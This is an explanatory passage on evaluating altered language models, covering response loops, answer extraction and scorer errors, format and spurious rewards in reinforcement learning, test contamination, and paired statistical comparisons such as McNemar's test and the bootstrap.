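If the changed model fails, the first step is to find where the loop begins. A model that answers correctly and then rambles, as Mistral did without layer 24, wastes computation and may confuse a scoring program, but it can still solve the problem. When the loop begins before any answer, the response counts as wrong, but the cause is unclear. The model may have been unable to find the next step, as Pipis and colleagues describe, or greedy decoding may have trapped it on a problem it could otherwise solve. Running the same items again with sampling helps distinguish these causes, as does a test that leaves no room for a loop, such as the one-digit arithmetic problems.

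Passing these checks rules out heavy damage of the kind that Auto Steer caused, but little else. An alteration can make a model get a few decisive digits wrong while barely changing perplexity, as in the earlier four-digit example, and without causing repetition or broken sentences. The checks are still useful when the evaluator scores answers, because broken text cannot explain errors in the responses that passed.

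To find how many correct answers were lost to loops, the evaluator has to compare the two models on the same problems. Suppose, in an invented case, that the original model solves 80 of 100 problems and the changed model solves 50, with 20 of the changed model's responses looping before they reach an answer. Loops are more common on hard problems, so the original model may have solved only 12 of those 20. In that case, loops account for only 12 of the 30 lost answers. On the other 80 problems, the original model solved 68 and the changed model solved 50, so the remaining 18 answers were lost in responses that read well.

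## Checking format and extracting answers

Before an evaluator can count right answers, a program has to find the answer in each response and compare it with the answer key. Errors in either step can look like a change in the model's ability. Suppose the key has "1/2" and a model, after being altered, switches from writing "1/2" to writing "0.5". A scorer that compares text character by character will mark the new answer wrong, and the model will appear to have become worse at mathematics. A more lenient scorer can make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers.

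### From text to a mark

Evaluators usually prompt the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as between two tags or inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around a formula. The scorer then looks there. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, includes code that finds the last box in a response and counts opening and closing braces to find where the box ends. A simpler pattern that stopped at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and the scorer would mark the fraction wrong.

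A strict scorer accepts an answer only in the requested place. A lenient one falls back on another method, such as taking the last number in the response or checking whether the right answer appears anywhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that taking the last number fails when the answer appears elsewhere, and fails worse on equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5.

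The table applies three scorers to four invented endings for the earlier problem about crates of apples, whose answer is 31.

| End of the response | Box, exact text | Last number | Contains "31" | Really right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{31.0}` | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes |
| 31 apples remain in the 3 crates | No answer | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 33 apples remain, not 31 | No answer | Right | Right | No |
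| `\boxed{131}` | Wrong | Wrong | Right | No |

The strict scorer misses both right answers, and the search for "31" accepts both wrong ones. The last-number rule marks two of the four responses correct, which matches the true total, but one of those two is wrong. A plausible overall score therefore doesn't prove that the scorer works, and errors like these make item-by-item comparisons of two models unreliable.

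An equivalence checker handles the first row. It converts both answers to numbers or symbolic expressions and tests whether their difference is zero. This can be too lenient when the form of the answer matters. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem asking for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The answer is 3√13, but a checker that compares decimals would also accept 10.8167. Whether the decimal should count as correct depends on whether the evaluator is testing geometry or instruction-following. A checker can also reject a correct answer, for example if it treats the comma in "2,548" as a separator between two answers.

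Altering a model can change how it writes, so the scorer's error rate may differ between the original and altered models. It helps to run a strict and a lenient scorer on both. If the difference between the models' scores depends on which scorer is used, someone should read the responses on which the scorers disagree. Marking a random sample of each model's responses by hand also shows errors that both scorers make.

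### Scoring options without generating an answer

Multiple-choice tests offer a method that needs no extraction. The program puts each option after the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens. For a question $q$ and an option $a$ with $m$ tokens,

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. As in the one-digit arithmetic test, the model writes no text, so loops, token limits and missing boxes can't affect the result. This helps separate what a model has lost from how it presents its answers. But a model that can no longer write a usable response will still get some answers right, if only by chance.

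Option scoring can understate ability too. Log-probabilities are negative or zero, so each extra token tends to lower an option's total, and a long correct option may score below a short wrong one. Dividing the total by the number of tokens reduces this problem but may favour long options whose later words are easy to predict.

### Splitting accuracy into three parts

When the model does write its own answers, answer accuracy is the product of three shares:

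$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{finished}}{\text{all}} \times \frac{\text{parsed}}{\text{finished}} \times \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{parsed}}$$

The terms on the right are the finish rate, the parse rate among finished responses, and the accuracy among parsed responses. Here "parsed" and "correct" count only finished responses.

Suppose a model finishes every response, but the scorer can parse only 60% of them. If 80% of the parsed answers are right, the score is 48%. After a change to the model, the scorer can parse 95% of the responses. The score rises 28 points to 76%, even though the share of parsed answers that are right is still 80%. A change that damaged only the formatting could lower the score by the same amount, and a reader who saw only the two totals might mistake the drop for a loss of reasoning.

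Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, report a case in which format and correctness moved in opposite directions. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before further training, 87.3% of its responses had the right format and 61.7% had the right answer. After fine-tuning on a fixed set of worked solutions, 88.7% had the right format but only 51.3% had the right answer, so an evaluator who checked only the format would have seen a slight improvement.

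The share of responses that finish can also affect measured accuracy more than reasoning does. Xin and colleagues tried a training reward that grew with response length, and by the 54th training step 52.9% of responses reached the length limit. If unfinished responses count as wrong, accuracy cannot exceed 47.1%, however good the reasoning is. The same confound affects models that repeat some of their layers. Reporting how many unfinished responses already contained an answer would help, since some models, like Mistral without layer 24, keep generating text after solving the problem.

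### When only the easier problems survive

The accuracy among parsed responses seems to remove the effect of formatting, but it compares the two models on different problems. Suppose an evaluator gives both models 500 problems and the changed model produces a parseable answer on 260 of them. These figures are invented:

| Right answers | On the 260 problems the changed model answered | On the other 240 | On all 500 |
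|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 215 (83%) | 155 (65%) | 370 (74%) |
| Changed model | 150 (58%) | 0 | 150 (30%) |

On the 260 problems where the changed model's responses could be parsed, it scores 58% and the original scores 83%, a loss of 25 points. Comparing that 58% with the original's overall score of 74% makes the loss look like only 16 points, because the 260 problems are easier than the rest. The same error can make a damaged model look better than the original. If the changed model had matched the original on the 260 problems and failed to answer the others, its accuracy among parsed responses would have been 83%, nine points above the original's overall score.

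The problems with parsed answers are likely to be easier, because loops are more common on hard problems and hard problems need longer solutions, which are more likely to hit the token limit. This selection also affects the earlier case in which parsing rose from 60% to 95%. If the newly parsed problems were harder than the others, a constant 80% accuracy on parsed answers would mean that the model had improved.

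Scoring both models on the same 260 problems corrects the comparison but leaves out the other 240. For those, the evaluator can raise the token limit, or stop the response and add "The answer is" to make the model give an answer. The evaluator should use the same method for both models. A forced answer may be worse than the one the model would have reached by itself, so accuracy on forced answers should be reported separately.

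### Recognising an answer and producing one

A model may fail to write an answer that it can still pick from a list. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested how often pruning causes this. They pruned with WANDA, which scores each weight by its size and the activations it multiplies, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero without retraining. At the setting they studied most, WANDA removed half of the weights.

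Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they tested it on TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions about given passages. They chose TyDiQA because the same pruning does much more damage in some languages than in others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

The researchers tested the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages, asking each question in three ways. In open generation, the prompt contained the passage and the question, and the model wrote a short answer with greedy decoding. In the second version, the prompt also listed the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model wrote its choice. In multiple-choice scoring, the program compared the log-probabilities of the four options. The main comparison included only questions that the original model got right in both open generation and multiple-choice scoring, so every failure in it appeared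 after pruning.

Many of these questions became "MC-only", meaning that the pruned model no longer wrote the answer but still scored it highest among the options. This happened to 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Few questions failed in both formats. Averaged over languages, open generation lost 0.21 of the accuracy it could lose, compared with 0.10 when the prompt listed candidates and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring. The layer-pruned models of Shrestha and colleagues showed a similar gap.

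Wen and colleagues argue that pruning mostly lowers an answer's rank without erasing it. They tested this by checking where the first token of the right answer ranked among all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. After pruning, the median rank was 3.5 for MC-only questions and 17 for questions that the original model had already failed. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so a small drop from first place is enough to lose an answer.

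On 100 questions per language, pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Sampling found a correct answer to about 30% of the questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding, compared with about 20% for the original model. Users would benefit from this recovery only if they could tell which of the ten answers was right. Sampling recovered 59% of greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali, the language with the largest MC-only share, so demotion explains the Bengali losses less well.

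Showing the model what an answer should look like was clearly not enough to improve accuracy. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list of candidates, 42.2% with a list of three wrong answers and 32.1% with four unrelated ones, but 75.8% when the list contained the right answer. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with ones that shared more letter sequences with the right answer, the MC-only share barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

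These controls don't fully establish what the model recognises. The wrong options, including those with similar spelling, were answers to other questions in the same language. Most of them probably don't appear in the passage, while the right answer usually does. A pruned model might therefore score well by favouring whichever option matches the passage, without understanding the question.

The scoring of written answers raises another doubt. The program ignored punctuation and capitalization and checked whether the response contained the reference answer. In the paper's example, the question is when the Azores were discovered. The original model writes "Around 1427" and the pruned model writes "the 15th century". The pruned model's answer counts as an error, although it is only vaguer, since 1427 is in the 15th century. If pruning makes answers less specific or changes their wording, some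 MC-only cases come from the scoring method. The researchers report that two other text-matching measures showed the same trend, but those measures also compare wording.

When the prompt included one solved example, the gap between the original and pruned models shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have clarified the expected style of answer as well as making the answer easier to produce, so the result fits both explanations.

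The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct (39% MC-only), in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (50%), and on a second set of questions. It did not hold for the smaller Qwen3 models, where pruning hurt multiple-choice scoring at least as much as open generation. Of the Qwen3 sizes tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed a clearly positive gap. Size alone can't explain this, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than both and had a large gap. Pruning with text from all the languages, instead of English only, improved both kinds of score but barely changed the gap between them.

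These results are for short answers about a passage, from models pruned heavily without retraining. Multi-step arithmetic may behave differently, because if the correct digit is no longer ranked first early in a solution, every later line can be wrong. Still, the study gives a good reason to report both multiple-choice and written-answer accuracy. A model's multiple-choice score may stay stable even when it can no longer answer in writing, while a fall in greedy accuracy may exaggerate how much the model has lost.

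### Rewarding the box instead of the answer

If damaged formatting can lower a model's score without any loss of reasoning, then teaching a model only format should be able to raise its score. Researchers have tested this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each training problem, a program assigns each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Normally the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A format reward is 1 for any response in the required form, even if the answer is wrong.

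Shao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Their format reward required only a box with something in it. These were the gains:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Match with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Match with a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 half of the time | 21.4 |
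| Non-empty box | 13.8 |

The model gained nearly half as much from rewards for filling in the answer box as from rewards for correct answers, and it gained more from random rewards than from box-filling rewards. But Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from format, random or wrong-answer rewards, and some became worse.

Xin and colleagues found larger effects from rewarding format alone. Their reward used a symbolic mathematics library to check that the answer was a valid expression, again without checking whether it was correct. The table gives their MATH-500 scores.

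| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra maths training | 31.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0 | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral-7B (a Mistral model) | 51.4 | 52.0 | 61.8 |

DeepSeek-Math is the clearest example of a model that was probably failing to present its answers. It was built for mathematics but scored 1%, and a reward containing no mathematical information raised its score to 27.4%. Mathstral gained almost nothing from the format reward but ten points from the correctness reward, so its remaining errors were not only in presentation. The Llama result appears to conflict with Shao and colleagues' result, but this Llama had additional training in mathematics, and Xin and colleagues say their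 method works only if the starting model already has strong latent ability.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 85% of the improvement came within the first 15 training steps, when the format and correctness rewards gave nearly the same results. After that, the format reward produced little further gain. The researchers also drew 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem. The untrained model and the model trained with the format reward each had at least one right answer for 94.0% of the problems, compared with 94.4% for the model trained with the correctness reward. The researchers conclude that training brings out existing knowledge and adds little that is new. However, scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect new ability, and a model can sometimes guess correctly in 64 attempts.

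The three-part split shows how much of the improvement could come from format. In a separate run at temperature 0.6, the format reward raised the share of well-formed responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and the share of right answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the scorer gave no marks to badly formed responses, 70.7% of the well-formed ones were right before training. At that rate, better formatting alone would have raised the share of right answers to 68.1%, which accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. By the same calculation, better formatting accounts for only 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained with the correctness reward. These estimates are rough because they assume that the newly well-formed responses were as likely to be right as those that were already well-formed.

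Format rewards do not always help. *What Broke & Why* describes a common complaint in online forums that the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. An overly strict format rule can also do harm. *PrAg-PO* discusses a reward that required fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop models from adding gibberish after answering. This rule could make training collapse early and substantially reduce performance. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that format rewards produced much smaller gains in models that had already learned to follow instructions. On five test sets, a format reward raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct by 0.5 to 3.8 points.

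### What the uninformative rewards were teaching

Formatting does not fully explain the Qwen results, since a random reward doesn't favour boxed answers. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run it. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. With each of the weak or spurious rewards, the share of responses with code rose to around 90% or more. When the researchers rewarded a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python, the format reward no longer improved the model.

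Random rewards can have this effect because the training algorithm, GRPO, includes a clipping rule that discourages large changes in a token's probability. In the study, the upper limit was 1.2 times the token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its limit of 1.02, but one at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. The rule therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to write. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same drift in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved towards whichever option the starting model preferred, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

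This drift helps only if what the model already does most often tends to produce correct answers. Qwen's responses with code were usually correct. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right less often with code than without it, and the format reward made the model worse. When the researchers also required the response to contain no Python, its score rose by 8.9 points.

### Did the models remember the test?

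Qwen's developers trained it on a lot of mathematical text, which may have included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes the surprising reinforcement-learning results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to find the layers through which a spurious reward switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion is weak because it would also include any question for which training merely got the model to put a correct answer in the box.

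Some evidence suggests that models are not simply recalling answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays as accurate when the numbers in familiar problems are changed, which it could not do by repeating memorised answers. Xin and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on three test sets they consider uncontaminated. Average accuracy was 5.2% before training, 14.6% with the format reward and 16.3% with the correctness reward. AIME 2025, one of these sets, has only 30 problems, so its rise from 3.3% to 16.7% means the model solved four more problems. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correctness rewards on AIME 2025, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

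*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies random rewards, defends its results by arguing that its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses overlap in the training problems, but a model could still have been trained on the test problems from other sources. Contamination may therefore plausibly have contributed to the MATH-500 gains, though the results on newer tests suggest that it is not the only cause.

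### Did the untrained models score too low?

Another objection is that reported gains may be measured from a baseline that is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them gave the untrained model a lower score than official or standardised evaluations do. They list poor answer parsing, unsuitable prompts, unusual temperatures and different token limits among the possible causes. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the score others had measured for the untrained model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also concludes that many claims in this field do not hold up under careful re-evaluation.

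The measured gain from a format reward can depend heavily on the evaluation settings. Xin and colleagues measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 50.8% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and 61.7% at temperature 0.6. The format reward added about 22 points in the first setting and 8.4 in the second. The two evaluations may differ in other ways too, but it would be hard to describe the extra 13 points in the first as reasoning that the model had learned.

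Prompts can raise scores by similar amounts. Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, slightly more than it had gained from the format reward. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task added 19.4 points. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* cautions that large gains on Qwen models need not mean that the models have become more capable.

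Training may have improved a model even if its reported baseline was too low, because a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount. Checking this requires evaluating both versions with the same settings, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the trained weights and individual responses needed to do so. In Xin and colleagues' result at temperature 0.6, the gain shrank considerably but did not disappear, which suggests that training produced part of the original gain.

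*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) gives an example of output from a model with a low baseline score. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was asked for the roots of a cubic equation. It copied out the question and then wrote ".Highlight" repeatedly, without giving an answer. After training on one unrelated problem, it could work through the equation. The researchers also tried giving that training problem an absurd answer, 929725, which the model did not learn to produce. Its best MATH-500 score during training was 64.4%, compared with 74.8% when the training answer was right and 39.8% when the researchers switched off every part of the training objective. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about the correct answer.

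The same caution applies when altering a model lowers its score. Before attributing the drop to lost reasoning, the evaluator can rerun both the original and altered models with a few solved examples in the prompt, the recommended temperature and an adequate token limit. If the gap largely closes, much of the original drop came from failures to finish or present the answer. If the gap remains on problems where both models gave complete answers that could be parsed, formatting is no longer a good explanation.

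## Comparing answers item by item

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with loops and formatting, and the changed model still scores 1.5 points below the original. The change may have made the model worse, or the gap may be due to chance. The two total scores are not enough to tell which, so the evaluator has to compare the models' results on each item.

### Two runs, one table

Both models have to answer the same items with the same prompts, decoding settings, software and scoring program. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's GSM8K output, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The software that runs the model can affect scores as much. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 4-bit weights, and its average score over several benchmarks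 fell from 57% to 18%. The loss was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in different software, so they suspect a bug in the first program.

That version is quantized, which means it stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Most item-by-item studies are about quantization, but the same comparison works for any alteration to a model.

The evaluator records whether each model got each item right, counting unfinished and unparsed responses as wrong. This invented example has 1,000 items:

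| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 680 | 60 | 740 |
| Original model wrong | 45 | 215 | 260 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

A flip is an item on which one model is right and the other wrong. Of the 1,000 items, 60 went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, so 10.5% flipped. Accuracy fell by (60 − 45)/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

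Each saved result needs an item identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept its results for every item but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run a paired test. For that reason, it calls its claim of equivalence "suggestive".

### Equal scores, different answers

If 60 items had flipped in each direction, the two models would have had the same accuracy while differing on 12% of the items. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed models after finding many such cases. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. As they removed more of the last layers of a Llama 2 model, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly while accuracy changed little. On GSM8K, two of the quantization methods flipped 12 to 30% of the items.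 These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

Gains and losses can nearly cancel because a model's wrong answers change more often than its right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the gap in probability between the model's top two options, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes more of its wrong answers. This partly offsets the fact that a random change to a right answer always makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right only a third of the time. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, against 13.2% of the wrong ones. With a hypothetical starting accuracy of 60% on 1,000 questions, the model would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, it would gain about 18, for a net loss of only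 1.2 points. Most gains of this kind occur by chance on questions where the top two options were nearly tied, so they are poor evidence of a new ability.

Singh found the same cancellation in public evaluation records. Across 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, the median share of items that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some items still flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, the compressed model missed 34 of 198 questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 others that the original had missed.

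Kübler and colleagues object to treating flips as a sign of damage. They tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that do some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. One flipped 8.7% of the items with no measurable loss of accuracy. The other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, too much to be due to chance in a test of 25,282 items. The flip rates were similar, but a larger share of the second model's flips went from right to wrong.

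Whether flips matter therefore depends on the claim. Someone who wants a drop-in replacement should care about every changed answer. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with more flips tended to get lower scores from GPT-4 in open-ended conversation. For the claim that a changed model can still solve a kind of problem, comparing the number of correct answers lost and gained is better evidence.

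Dutta and colleagues also recommend KL divergence, which measures how far the changed model's token probabilities are from the original's, but it cannot replace checking answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the same average divergence changes fewer top-ranked tokens on GSM8K than in ordinary text, because a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Even a count of changed tokens would not show how many final answers changed.

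### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether the flips lean towards losses by more than chance would explain. If the alteration makes no difference to accuracy, a flipped item is equally likely to have gone either way, like a tossed coin. Items on which the models agree carry no information about this and drop out. With $b$ items going from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right,

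$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60-45}{\sqrt{105}} \approx 1.46.$$

A fair coin would give an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time ($p \approx 0.14$). At the usual threshold of 0.05, the evaluator has not detected a difference.

This formula is an approximation, and the exact binomial test gives about 0.17. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 flips and a corrected approximation otherwise, which is reasonable. Kübler and colleagues always use the exact test and test only whether losses outnumber gains, which would give about 0.09 here. That is legitimate if the evaluator decided before seeing the results to look only for losses.

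The size of the loss matters as well as the p-value. Give each item a score of 1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the loss $d$, and if $f$ is the share of items that flipped, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.105-0.015^2}{1000}} \approx 0.010,$$

or about 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 1.5, from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.5.

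An evaluator with only the two totals would have to treat them as independent. At an accuracy of about 74%, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.0 points, twice the paired figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no extra model runs. Pairing reduces the standard error because both models tend to get the same questions wrong.

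The paired bootstrap reaches nearly the same interval by simulation:

1. Keep each item's two results together as a pair.
2. Draw 1,000 pairs at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats.
3. Compute the difference in accuracy on this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

A bootstrap that draws separate items for each model loses the pairing and gives the wider interval of an unpaired comparison. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. It is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the difference in accuracy among parsed responses. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that runs their tests on the output of a widely used evaluation program, and *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired comparisons.

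### How many items the test needs

A test with too few items will miss real losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of $\delta$ at the 0.05 threshold, the evaluator needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{f-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

items. If 10% of the items flip, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 1,950 items, and a 1-point loss takes about 7,800. An unpaired comparison would need about 7,700 items for the 2-point loss if the original's accuracy is 74%. More flips make a loss of a given size harder to see, since they add noise in both directions. The evaluator can estimate the flip rate from a small trial run.

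The 1,000 items in the example were too few to reliably detect a loss of 1.5 points. If that were the true loss, a test of that size would detect it only about 31% of the time. Small competition sets are far less reliable. If the answers to three of AIME's 30 problems change from right to wrong and none change the other way, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.25.

Pooling several benchmarks gives more items but may hide a loss confined to one of them. One 8-bit model that Kübler and colleagues tested lost only 0.11 points overall ($p = 0.21$), but a test for the worst-hit benchmark flagged it ($p = 0.014$). They run three such tests and raise an alarm if any p-value is below 0.05, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. If an alteration may harm arithmetic but not summaries, it is better to decide in advance to test arithmetic separately.

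### When a model disagrees with itself

If the models sample their answers, many flips are unrelated to the alteration. A model that solves an item with probability $p$ will get different results in two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for an item it solves half the time. Kübler and colleagues saw an unaltered model flip about 20% of its results on the MMLU-Pro exam between runs at the fairly low temperature of 0.3. Using the same random seed for the original and altered models does not prevent this, because the same random draw can select a different token when the probabilities differ even slightly.

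The remedy is to sample several answers per item from each model, average each model's scores on the item, and compute the standard error from the differences between these averages. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the scores are now fractions. Ten answers to one question still count as one item, not ten independent items. Miller gives an example for a single model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds noise.

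Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from sampling answers and the noise from the choice of questions across many pairs of models, and found that the noise from sampling answers was typically larger. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, a typical unpaired comparison can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Some papers rerun both models on a fixed set of questions and report the spread of the scores, but this measures only the noise from sampling answers. Wang points out that the spread could be zero even if another equally good set of questions would reverse the result.

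Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. Under greedy decoding, an item that the model would solve 60% of the time becomes one it always solves, and a 40% item becomes one it never solves, so scores vary more from question to question. In his true-or-false example, this triples the variance that resampling cannot remove. Greedy runs make sense if people will use the model that way. Otherwise, sampling several answers per item at the recommended temperature is the better test.

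Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable either. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which may change which token ranks first. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.3% of the items flipped. Changing the hardware, the number of processors or the software flipped 2.4 to 2.8%, though in theory none of these changes should affect the answers.

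It is therefore worth running the original model twice and making the same two-by-two table for the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison as a null test. A procedure that often finds a "difference" between two runs of the same model is faulty. The repeat run also gives a baseline for flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and changes of software or batch.

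The alteration may also involve chance. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of quantization, use a small sample of text to decide how to adjust the weights. Singh applied both to the same models with five different draws of that text. For one Qwen model on GSM8K, the average scores differed by 0.58 points, with 9.1% of items favouring GPTQ and 8.5% favouring AWQ. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the higher-scoring method depended on the draw. A result from a pruned model retrained with a single random seed has the same weakness, and the evaluator has to repeat the alteration to fix it, because adding test items can't.

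### Questions that belong together

All the formulas so far assume independent items. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one question into several languages. If a changed model misreads a passage, it may lose all the questions about it at once. The paired standard error then becomes

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i-d)\Big)^2},$$

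where $g$ runs over the groups and $d_i$ is the item score of 1, 0 or −1. Losses within one group now add up before squaring, so groups that flip together increase the standard error.

The correction can be large. For a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for a single model's score, compared with 0.44 when he ignored the grouping. Writing several versions of each problem also creates groups. If 1,000 items are really 250 problems in four wordings, and a model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the true standard error is twice what the simple formula gives. A bootstrap accounts for the grouping if it draws whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with paraphrases.

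### Chance level and ceilings

A model that is already guessing cannot get much worse. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, both before and after 6-bit quantization. Both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions, so they gave different answers on about 45%. Two models guessing independently would differ on about 50%. The equal scores are not evidence that quantization preserved ability, because the original model showed hardly any on this test.

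The flip count may not be reliable. In the same study, 8-bit quantization, usually a mild change, moved scores on a science test by about 10 to 17 points, up for one model and down for the other three. Going from 8 bits to 4 then changed little. This pattern suggests that Rababah and colleagues scored the original and quantized models differently.

Guessing also makes partial losses look smaller. Suppose a model answers a share $k$ of four-option questions correctly without guessing and guesses uniformly at random on the rest, so that its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. If its accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, a drop of less than half, $k$ falls from 60% to 20%, a drop of two-thirds.

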